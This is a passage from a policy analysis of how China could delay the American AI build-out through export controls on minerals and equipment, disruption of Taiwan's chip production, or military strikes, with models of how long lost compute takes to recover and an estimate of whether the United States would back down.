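The estimate for covert sabotage is the least certain. China has had years to prepare and American data centres have only commercial security, but outsiders cannot know whether China has people or equipment in place. A national slowdown would become more plausible if American developers concentrated their training at a few giant campuses, or if replacement parts were so scarce that each damaged site stayed closed for years. China could worsen a parts shortage without attacking anything, because it produces some of the parts.

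## Chinese materials and equipment in the American build-out

China could slow the American build-out by refusing to sell the materials and equipment it needs. Existing data centres would keep running, but companies would finish new ones later. The Chinese equipment already in American data centres and power networks creates a separate risk, because anyone with hidden control over it might be able to shut down a site in use. The evidence for the threat to supply is much stronger. China has openly restricted exports several times since 2023, but there is no public case of it using equipment it sold to sabotage an American data centre or power network.

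The United States still imports more than 95% of its servers but has largely stopped buying finished computing hardware from China, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for protection from imports. China's leverage comes from the minerals and components inside computers and the electrical equipment around them.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

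Data centres use rare-earth magnets in hard drives and cooling fans, and chipmaking machines need them too. Two other uses of rare earths are yttrium in the heat-resistant coatings on gas turbine blades and erbium in the amplifiers that boost light signals in long-distance fibres. China's dominance of refining is greatest for the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures.

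Most magnets go into cars, appliances and industrial machines, so AI companies could probably outbid other buyers in a partial shortage. A complete cut-off would be worse, since hardly anyone outside China refines heavy rare earths in quantity. Engineers can redesign some motors to use weaker magnets or none at all, but a new refinery usually takes several years and a new mine often takes more than ten.

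Gallium is used in lasers and power-control chips, and germanium in optical fibre. China began requiring export licences for both in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. The ban lasted almost a year and prices rose sharply, but there is little sign that it delayed any American data centre. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on both metals would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. Some of the banned trade also seems to have gone through other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony, also covered by the ban, were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

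Stockpiling a two-year supply of gallium for American industry would cost only about $220 million, even at ten times the 2025 price. That is roughly 0.03% of what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. But spare metal is hard to buy while China controls exports, and an American stockpile would not help the Asian factories that make many of the parts containing gallium. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, which has about $12 billion in funding to build a reserve of critical minerals for manufacturers.

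### Optical parts

AI data centres need optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back so thousands of chips can work together over fibre. The lasers in the fastest transceivers are usually made from indium phosphide wafers. China produces about 70% of the world's indium and has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025, as Zhou (2026) explains in *The Material Crunch*.

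In early May 2026, Coherent, an American maker of optical components in which Nvidia has invested $2 billion, warned of a shortage of indium phosphide. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined Trump's delegation to China, partly to raise the delays in Chinese export licensing. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) traces much of the problem to AXT, a major supplier to Coherent. AXT is the world's second-largest producer of indium phosphide wafers and makes most of them in China. It received its first export permits only in June 2025 and still had a large backlog a year later. The price of a six-inch wafer rose by 250% to $5,000. Lumentum, another American optics company, had sold everything it could make through 2028.

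American and Chinese negotiators discussed the licences before the summit, and China began approving a new batch of exports in late May, according to Han (2026), in *China's InP export relief falls short*. The timing suggests that lobbying helped, and that Beijing can adjust how much American optics companies receive without announcing a new policy. This makes licences more flexible than a ban.

Licences only partly explain the shortage, because it continued after China relaxed them. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported a severe shortage in August, and *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) described supply as still tight in late November. AI companies want more of these wafers than anyone can make, so even a modest Chinese restriction has a large effect.

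A new wafer plant usually takes two to three years to come online. Coherent planned to double production at its Texas plant in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. It also agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million to reserve capacity, according to *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026). Then in November a Chinese company announced a three-year, $601 million deal to supply Coherent's European factories, according to Yicai Global's *China's Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*. Coherent is therefore becoming more dependent on China in Europe even as it reduces that dependence in Texas. Companies that are short of parts will buy from any supplier that has them, including suppliers in China, which caused some of the shortage.

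Chinese companies are also the main suppliers of finished transceivers. They shipped about two thirds of the world's total in 2025 and earned about 60% of the revenue from data-network transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Kwon (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. They buy many of their most advanced optical parts abroad, so a trade war would hurt them too. American and other Asian firms also make transceivers, but they would need the same scarce lasers to replace Chinese output.

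In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers. Counterpoint warned that American cloud companies would bear much of the cost (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). The FCC's final rule in September left transceivers out. American dependence on them is a likely reason, but Trump was also about to host Xi Jinping in Washington and may not have wanted a new dispute. The FCC could return to the idea. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the agency's shift from restricting named suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign technology.

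### Transformers, switchgear and batteries

American imports of transformers, batteries and switchgear (equipment that connects, disconnects and protects circuits) rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025, the Coalition for a Prosperous America found. China's share of some transformer and switchgear categories is near 30%, according to Techstrong.it, far below its share of gallium or rare earths. South Korea, Japan, Mexico and several European countries also make this equipment.

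But the other suppliers have little spare capacity. *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026) reports that the average wait for a transformer was about 120 weeks in 2024, and that only one American company makes the special steel that most transformer cores need. If China provided 30% of all supply and stopped selling, and nobody else could produce more, a backlog that would have taken 120 weeks to clear would take about 171.

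AI companies would probably suffer less than that. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, so doubling its price would raise the total by less than 10%. A company in a hurry could afford that, but a small utility or a housing developer might not be able to. Even buyers who can pay more cannot always get a transformer in time, though, and one missing item can stop a whole project. Only about a third of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity due in 2026 was under construction when that article appeared, though Chinese policy was not the cause.

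China's dominance is much greater in batteries, where it makes well over 80% of the world's supply. Derentz and colleagues warn that buying from allies does not solve the problem. In the first half of 2026 the United States imported more battery storage systems from South Korea and Japan than from China, but these often contain Chinese parts. A Chinese ban on exporting those parts could delay an order from a Korean factory. Data centres could use older lead-acid batteries for some of their backup power, and companies are developing sodium and zinc batteries, but few factories make them at the necessary scale.

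The estimates below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They assume that China cuts off supplies completely and that other countries do not help Americans evade the cut-off.

| What China stops selling | First effect on AI construction | Time to replace most of the lost supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | Late deliveries of gas turbines, cooling equipment and chipmaking machines | Five years or more for heavy rare earths |
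| Gallium and germanium | Higher prices, then shortages of some lasers and power chips | Two to four years, with stockpiles covering part of the gap |
| Indium and its compounds | Fewer high-speed optical links | Two to three years |
| Optical transceivers | New sites wait for network equipment, possibly within months | One to two years if other makers can get lasers |
| Transformers and switchgear | Longer queues, mostly for buyers with less money than AI companies | Three to five years |
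| Batteries and their materials | Late backup power, and trouble smoothing the swings in AI servers' demand | Three to five years, longer for refined graphite |

None of these cut-offs would stop construction immediately, because companies hold some stock and have equipment on the way. Transceivers would probably run short first. A cut-off lasting a month or two might barely affect AI, even if it closed car factories.

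### Equipment already installed

The US government has suspected Chinese electrical equipment for years. In 2019 it seized a Chinese-built transformer and sent it to a national laboratory for examination, but it has never published the findings. Officials may have found something and kept it secret, or found nothing and seen no reason to say so.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American specialists who took apart Chinese inverters and batteries had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. (Inverters convert the current from solar panels or batteries into the kind the grid uses.) Such devices could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. The report relied on anonymous sources, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the specialists had found. Nobody showed that China had put them there for sabotage. They could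 have been intended for maintenance, or been part of a cheap circuit board that the manufacturer also used in other products.

An attacker may not need secret hardware. The same report said that someone in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. Many manufacturers keep a connection to their products to update software and fix faults. A government that controls the manufacturer might be able to misuse that connection.

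The risk depends on the type of equipment. A transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, and many have few electronic parts that anyone could reach remotely. Inverters and battery management systems depend on software, and Willey singles out battery management systems because outsiders may be able to reach and manipulate them. The main worry about Chinese transformers is therefore that China could cut off the supply, while Chinese batteries raise both that worry and the worry about remote manipulation.

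If the suspicions about Chinese equipment are right, units of the same model could fail at many sites at once, which would be difficult for hackers to achieve when they have to break into each network separately. China could probably do this only once, because American operators would disconnect any Chinese equipment that still worked, and buyers in other countries would wonder whether theirs was safe. Beijing would have to be willing to sacrifice a large export industry for the disruption, which seems likely only in a war or something close to one.

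On 26 August 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning power stations and the high-voltage grid. In the order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), he wrote that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" and that trade disruption could cut off supplies, but he cited no case of tampering. The order expands one he issued in 2020, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

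The new order covers transformers, inverters, batteries, backup generators, control systems and other equipment. It bans a purchase only if the energy secretary decides that the purchase involves a hostile country's equipment or services and poses an undue risk. The secretary can also make owners isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether secure replacements are available. The department has until 24 December to publish its rules. Manufacturers want the rules to be clearer about software, whose country of origin is often hard to establish, as Walton (2026) reported in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*.

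The order may not cover some of the equipment that matters most to AI. It excludes local distribution and applies to items used in high-voltage substations, control rooms and power stations. Batteries inside a data centre and some of the Chinese transformers that data centre builders have bought might fall outside that definition. Developers can still trace who designs, updates and services their equipment, as WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) recommends. They can also keep equipment off the internet, though this slows maintenance.

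If the United States bans Chinese equipment such as batteries before other suppliers can replace it, construction slows much as it would if China refused to sell. A ban is therefore easier to defend for inverters and battery controls, where tampering is plausible, than for simple transformers.

### The rare-earth confrontation of 2025

The main test of whether this leverage changes American policy came in 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Tariffs rose to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones before the two governments agreed in May to cut them. China issued licences slowly, and that month Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had too few magnets. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software and jet engine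 parts to China. It lifted those restrictions by July, after China agreed to approve more exports.

The second round began on 29 September, when the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. This "affiliates rule" would have covered thousands more Chinese businesses. On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which added five rare earths and covered batteries and graphite. China also claimed authority over foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses, would need case-by-case approval. If applied strictly, the rules would have given Beijing some say over TSMC's and ASML's supplies.

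Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. Three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea, and both governments eased their measures for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and lowered its tariffs by ten percentage points. China suspended the October controls, the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, and its own port fees. It kept the April licensing requirements for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. It also kept a ban on selling sensitive goods to American military users.

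China's leverage had some effect. American officials had said that export controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable, but they then suspended one in a trade deal. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had also shelved several measures against Chinese technology before a summit, including limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. The bulk-power order shows that this restraint did not last, or at least did not extend to the grid.

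When the one-year terms ran out in November 2026, China and the United States extended their truce by two months without settling the dispute. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October controls and of some tariffs and sanctions to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the Commerce Department's suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date. China's ban on gallium and germanium sales will stay suspended until 27 January, Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

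The short extension looks more like a joint decision than a reminder of China's power, which is how Global Rift interprets it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already described a two-month extension in September as more time to negotiate. Still, short terms help whichever government is more prepared for a confrontation. Beijing can restore the controls by letting the suspension expire, and Washington can do the same with the affiliates rule.

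The events that followed are better evidence of the limits of China's leverage. On 19 November a new American rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres outside China now need a licence for those chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies. The Treasury, which has led the trade talks with China, helped direct the drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American officials therefore presumably knew how China might react. China still announced the gallium extension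 five days after the rule took effect.

Beijing may yet retaliate in January. So far, China has used its minerals to get a new American restriction suspended, but has not stopped Washington from adding others. It has never publicly demanded that American companies slow their AI development. Giving up a bid for superintelligence would be a much larger concession for the United States than giving up a blacklist rule, so China's success in 2025 is weak evidence that such a demand would work.

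### If both sides stopped selling

The United States and its allies control things that China needs just as badly, above all the best AI chips and ASML's lithography machines. China already can't buy the most advanced of those machines. Its chip factories also rely on American and other foreign tools for older production processes, and on the spare parts and servicing that keep those tools working. Chinese firms have stockpiled tools, but a full cut-off would gradually reduce what their factories could make.

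China's export controls would probably hurt the United States sooner than American chip controls would hurt China. A car factory without magnets can stop within weeks, as Ford found, and its laid-off workers can vote, while a Chinese data centre that can't buy new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones. So in the first few months an American president would face more pressure to settle than Xi would, though China would also lose export earnings and jobs.

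Over five or ten years, the advantage would probably move to the United States. Refining gallium or rare earths is dirty and often unprofitable, but the chemistry is well known and other countries have done it. Reproducing ASML's best machines is much harder. ASML and its suppliers needed decades to develop them, and China has spent heavily trying to catch up.

A mutual cut-off would also affect AI differently from the rest of the economy, because if neither country could add AI compute, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold lead. To start catching up, China would have to slow the growth of American compute much more than its own, while losing foreign chips and tools. Mineral controls are thus better suited to making a trade war painful than to helping China overtake the United States in AI. They could still matter if Beijing only wanted to delay an American project for a year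 or two while it looked for another solution.

Each use of this leverage also encourages the victim to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. The United States responded faster to the 2025 controls. The Pentagon bought a stake in America's main rare-earth producer and guaranteed it a minimum price, and Washington signed minerals agreements with Australia, Japan and others. American chip controls have had a similar effect in China, where the government pays companies to develop chips and tools they once bought abroad.

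Beijing therefore has reason to save its strongest controls for something it cares about more than tariffs, and to use them before the alternatives are ready. For most of these materials, that will take several years. If American companies fully automate AI research before then, their new data centres will still depend on Chinese supplies.

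## Taiwan's chip factories and the time needed to replace lost computing power

The American build-out of AI data centres depends on Taiwan even more than on China. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwanese factories that face China across a strait 130 km wide at its narrowest point. If those factories were destroyed, existing American data centres would keep running, but companies would lose most of the chips they plan to install next.

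How long any damage lasts depends heavily on future chip deliveries, because most installed chips are new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if chips never wore out. A company that lost its chips today could therefore replace them fairly quickly, as long as deliveries continued.

### Taiwan's share of chips and packaging

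Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to over 90%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts it at over 90% of world capacity. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, gives 92% for the most complex logic chips, citing a 2023 paper from the US International Trade Commission. A Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62%. TrendForce, a market research firm, counted 71% in 2021.

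The figures probably differ mainly because some analysts count older processes as advanced. The higher figures are the better guide to AI, because leading AI chips use TSMC's newest or nearly newest processes. Trade data also supports them. As of January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, came from Taiwan, according to the economics consultancy Chmura.

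TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. In 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said key measures of the plants' performance were approaching Taiwanese levels (Wang and Kuo, *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*). In July TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, enough for 12 advanced chip and packaging plants (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). The company scheduled another groundbreaking for 4 December, with Trump as a speaker (PBS News, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*, 2026).

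Most of this capacity is years away. The first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. When TSMC's plan was $165 billion, TrendForce expected the United States to have just over 20% of advanced capacity by 2030 and Taiwan to have 58%, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. The larger plan might raise the American share, though probably not by much before 2030. For now, more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan.

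If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI companies could outbid other buyers for the remaining tenth of capacity. Based on 2025 figures, that would cover most of the processors they need. But their needs have grown since, and some of that capacity belongs to Samsung and Intel, whose processes differ from TSMC's. Redesigning a chip for another company's process usually takes a year or more.

Packaging is the tighter limit. Nvidia and Apple both have chips made in Arizona, but most of them still go back to Taiwan for packaging, according to Reuters reporting cited by t.media. TSMC aims to begin packaging in Arizona before 2029 and is working with Amkor, an American packaging company, to speed this up. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that the company is also turning a small city there into one of the world's largest packaging bases. According to Taiwan's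 Central News Agency, *The New York Times* concluded in June 2026 that packaging had made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before. American factories cannot finish many of the AI processors they make until the Arizona packaging plants open.

Chip supply also has little slack. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make many of the newest AI processors, are running at full capacity. TSMC is aiming for 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and 125,000 wafers of advanced packaging. Wei has said that a shortage of chips, not power, is holding back AI, according to the newsletter Stratechery. Companies waiting for chips are unlikely to have many spares.

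### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would stop and inspect some ships bound for Taiwan, and Beijing would call this law enforcement. Chip output might barely fall at first. The newsletter Doomberg quotes a scenario by the scholar Eyck Freymann in which China tightens its hold on Taiwan in small steps, none of which automatically breaks a supply chain. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so inspecting ships would not stop them. China could still delay the fuel, gases and chemicals that the factories import by sea, and relax the inspections when it got what it wanted. China has already used export licences for indium phosphide in a similar way.

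A full blockade would do more damage because it would cut off fuel. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported natural gas and normally stores less than two weeks' supply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade for a 2025 study and found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Coal would last longer than gas, and the government could ration electricity and serve chip factories first. But an advanced chip spends about three months in production, and even a short power cut can ruin many of the wafers on the line. Taiwan's packaging plants would stop as well, so most of the processors made in Arizona could not be packaged.

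The factories would survive a blockade, so output could recover within months of ships reaching Taiwan again. Taiwan faced a much milder test in 2026, when the war in the Gulf threatened its supplies of natural gas and of helium, which chipmakers use for cooling. Chmura warned of looming shortages, but there is little sign that they held back AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters. In a blockade, Taiwan could not make up the loss by buying from other suppliers.

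An invasion could stop production for years. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in the fighting. China would gain little from any plant it captured intact. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. They also depend on their engineers, and 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. A war would also cut off much of the technical support for TSMC's Arizona plants.

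Other countries could build new factories, but they would all have to wait for lithography machines from ASML, which ships only about 50 of its most advanced type a year. In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators that a halt to TSMC's production would cost the world economy between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years. Her estimate is three years old and covers the whole economy, but it suggests US intelligence expected a slow recovery.

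Economic forecasts are a poor guide to what would happen to AI. The trade commission paper estimated that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. AI companies would readily pay that much more, but in a war hardly anyone would have finished chips to sell.

### How fast deliveries replace lost compute

This illustration uses round numbers and is not a forecast. Suppose a country has compute *C* on the day of an attack, and that its compute would have doubled every *T* months without the attack. After *t* months it would have had *C* × 2^(*t*/*T*), so deliveries would have added *C* × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1).

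If the attack destroys 90% of installed compute but deliveries continue as planned, the country has 0.1*C* plus those deliveries. It returns to *C* when 2^(*t*/*T*) equals 1.9, after about 0.93*T*. If the attack also stops 90% of deliveries, the country has 0.1*C* × 2^(*t*/*T*) and returns to *C* when 2^(*t*/*T*) equals 10, after about 3.3*T*.

Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's figures, so *T* is now about nine months. With that value, the country regains its old level of compute after about eight months in the first case and 30 months in the second.

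Even after the country regained its old level of compute, it would still have much less than it had expected by then. The table shows how many months behind its original schedule it would reach various levels of compute.

| What the attack removes | Same compute as before | Twice as much | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% of deliveries | 0 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
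| 90% of both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If a country's data centres are destroyed, the resulting delay shrinks over time because later chip deliveries are much larger than what the country lost. Stopping deliveries causes no delay at first, but the delay then grows. For a developer that needs ten times today's compute to build superintelligence, losing its data centres would delay it by about a month, and losing its chip supply would delay it by more than two years.

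The two recovery times depend on how fast total computing capacity grows. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was doubling every seven months, which would shorten the recovery times to about six and 23 months. If capacity doubled only once a year, they would lengthen to about 11 and 40 months.

The bottom two rows also assume that the lost deliveries never recover, which fits the destruction of Taiwan's factories better than a blockade. If a blockade stopped all deliveries for a year and the factories then produced at the rate planned for that date, the country would reach four times its old compute only about four months late. More realistically, TSMC would also stop expanding during the blockade. If growth then resumed from where it had left off, the country would reach every later level of compute a year late.

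### A model of strikes on compute

AI progress depends on more than compute. Better software lets a developer do more with the same chips. A quantitative model of military strikes on AI, posted online in 2026, is meant to account for this by measuring "effective compute", the physical amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that needs half as many operations to reach the same result doubles effective compute.

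The model starts with estimates of the effective compute needed for two milestones, AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers and then superintelligence. It combines a forecast of world chip production with Epoch AI's data on where the chips are. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the date of the attack, because the model assumes that the United States blocks more of China's chip imports, smuggling and remote access. A separate model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much faster software research goes with more compute. The main model then removes the chips that an attack would destroy and calculates how much later each milestone arrives.

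A minimal strike, one of three levels of attack, hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Even when a minimal strike on data centres destroys 90% of a country's compute, it delays progress toward superintelligence only a little, because new chips soon make up the loss. A strike on the supply chain can cause nearly ten times as much delay, but it becomes much less effective as superintelligence gets closer, because developers have already installed most of the chips they need.

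A medium strike hits data centres and the supply chain together. The maximum delay is not much longer than from a strike on the supply chain alone, but the attack stays effective until later, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. In a maximal strike, the attacker also keeps destroying 90% of the new compute coming online each month. This causes the longest delays, but it amounts to an open-ended bombing campaign against a nuclear power.

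The author suggests treating strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years. In the author's model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delays it by more than three years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence over an arms race, reached a similar conclusion without a numerical model. It argues that better algorithms and hardware do not depend on big clusters in particular places, so sabotage could slow AI down but is unlikely to stop it for good.

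A delay of one to three years would still matter a great deal. If the American lead is only about six months, an unharmed China could overtake the United States in that time. Even if strikes cannot stop superintelligence, they might therefore change who builds it first, depending on how well the United States used its remaining chips and how many China lost.

### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, a government could take over most of the surviving compute and pool it in one laboratory. In the model, the leading American company gets 90% of both the surviving compute and new deliveries, and uses all of it for research. Pooling in the same month as a medium strike nearly cancels the delay caused by the strike. If the attack hits only the supply chain, the leading laboratory can end up with more compute than in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten Washington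 into pooling compute, which would speed up the project that China wanted to slow down.

Suppose American companies have 72% of the world's AI compute and the leading laboratory uses 10%. An attack that destroys 80% of American compute leaves about 14% of the original world total. If the government gives the laboratory 90% of what remains, it has about 13%, more than before the attack. China would have to destroy about 85% of American compute to leave the laboratory worse off.

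The 10% is a rough guess. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, not all of it used for AI, and OpenAI's at between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories' shares could be much larger within a few years. If the leading laboratory already used 20%, destroying about 69% of American compute would be enough to leave it worse off. Pooling helps less as the laboratories grow because they have less unused compute to take over.

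Pooling compute would be easier because five companies own most of it, and the government would have to deal only with them to reach that share. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, which could assign the two labs more chips without moving any hardware.

But those chips already have other users. Google DeepMind, for example, cannot use much of Google's compute, because Google rents it to other companies or needs it elsewhere. Reassigning chips would take AI away from businesses that depend on it, some of which might be essential during a war. Google's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, and a laboratory cannot easily train one model on chips scattered across the country. It could still use them for smaller experiments and for running AI systems that do research, which might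 be the more valuable use if AI did most of the research. Even so, it seems optimistic to assume that all this could happen within a month.

### Assumptions that could change the delay

The model assumes that the United States keeps paying for new data centres on the original schedule. Its author accepts that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund buildings that China might destroy, and suggests that the government could take over. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so they increasingly depend on outside finance. The government might have to step in because investors might withdraw that finance when the companies needed it most.

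A war over Taiwan would also shrink the economy that would pay to replace the lost computing power. The Bloomberg analysis estimates that American GDP would fall by 6.6% in the first year. A 2022 industry study put the possible loss at 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving (reported by *The New York Times* and described in Lahiri's *Washington's Nightmare*, 2026). Washington might still find the money, as governments often do in wartime. If it did not, replacement would take longer than in the model.

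Software progress is harder to judge because nobody knows how much it depends on very large experiments. The model assumes that research would slow when compute disappears, but that laboratories would keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have left. Progress would slow more than that if most discoveries come from a few very large experiments, and less if AI researchers can learn nearly as much from small ones. In either case, the algorithms already discovered would survive as long as someone had kept copies.

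The model covers only physical attacks on compute. It leaves out cyberattacks and attacks on researchers or the power supply, each of which could lengthen the delay. Surviving chips are useless without electricity, for example. It also leaves out panic, confusion and engineers who refuse to work at a site that might be bombed.

The author expects a serious attack to involve at least several dozen sites, some with several buildings, but that number may be too low. It assumes that most future compute will be at a few dozen very large campuses. That may prove right, but more than half of today's compute is outside the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Destroying 90% of American compute would probably take hundreds of successful attacks.

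Given these errors, an attack that worked as planned might cause a longer delay than the model predicts, but it would also be harder for China to carry out.

### What a strike would cost China

The author judges a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets than the United States would in a first strike on China, and its forces are much less able to fight far from home. The short range of its conventional missiles, described earlier, supports this. The United States would probably hit Chinese data centres in return, and China has far fewer of them. Attacking TSMC would also damage China's own AI industry, because many of its best chips are Nvidia designs that TSMC made and that China obtained legally or through smugglers.

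The judgement is convincing for attacks on the American mainland. It is weaker for Taiwan, which is within range of most of China's forces and which China might attack for reasons unrelated to AI. America's loss of Taiwanese chips would then be a side effect of the war.

China would still suffer badly from the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American one. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that even a blockade would shrink China's economy by about 7% in the first year. For AI chips, however, the essay on war timelines argues that Chinese production would suffer less than Taiwan's, because an enemy would have to bomb the Chinese factories to stop them. Both can be true, because China's economy would lose more from a shortage of ordinary chips than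 America's would, while Huawei kept making AI chips and American designers had almost nobody to package theirs.

Huawei makes very few AI chips, however. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is probably under 3% of world output. A year of production at that rate adds less than 2% to the compute now installed worldwide, so Huawei would need more than 30 years to raise China's share from about 10% to the American 72%, even if American deliveries stopped. Huawei plans to expand production, but it needs foreign memory chips, which a war might cut off.

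To catch up, though, China would only have to match the largest American project, not the whole American total. If Beijing pooled 90% of Chinese compute in one laboratory, that laboratory would have about 9% of the world's total, close to the 10% assumed above for the leading American project. If Washington pooled American compute too, the American project would have about 65%. A war that stopped Taiwan's factories could therefore give China a real chance of catching up, but only if the United States left its compute divided among competing companies and their customers.

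## Would China act, and would the United States give way?

Even if China could delay American AI by months, its leaders would have to decide to do it, and the United States might repair the damage and carry on. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If China expects this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If such attacks happen, Delaney sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

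### How the estimate works

The chance of all three premises holding is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Each 60% is the chance that a premise holds given that the earlier ones do, so the multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent, though Delaney says they largely are.

Out of 100 imagined futures, China is not afraid enough to act in 30. In another 28 it is afraid enough, but it either holds back or fails to delay the American project by six months. In the remaining 42 it causes that delay, and the United States then backs down in 25 and keeps going in 17. Those 17 are probably the most dangerous, because China has already attacked and still has the same reason to stop the project.

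These figures are one analyst's judgements, and no model or survey lies behind them. Modest changes make a large difference:

| Change to Delaney's figures | Chance that China attacks and the United States backs down |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 40% chance that China fears disempowerment, instead of 70% | 14% |
| 30% chance of a six-month delay, instead of 60% | 13% |
| 30% chance that the United States backs down, instead of 60% | 13% |
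| 90% chance that the United States backs down, instead of 60% | 38% |
| All three figures ten points lower | 15% |
| All three figures ten points higher | 39% |

Changing one figure at a time is somewhat artificial because, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. If the chance of the United States backing down fell to 40%, for example, the chance of a damaging attack might also fall, to 45%, and the result would be 13% instead of 17%.

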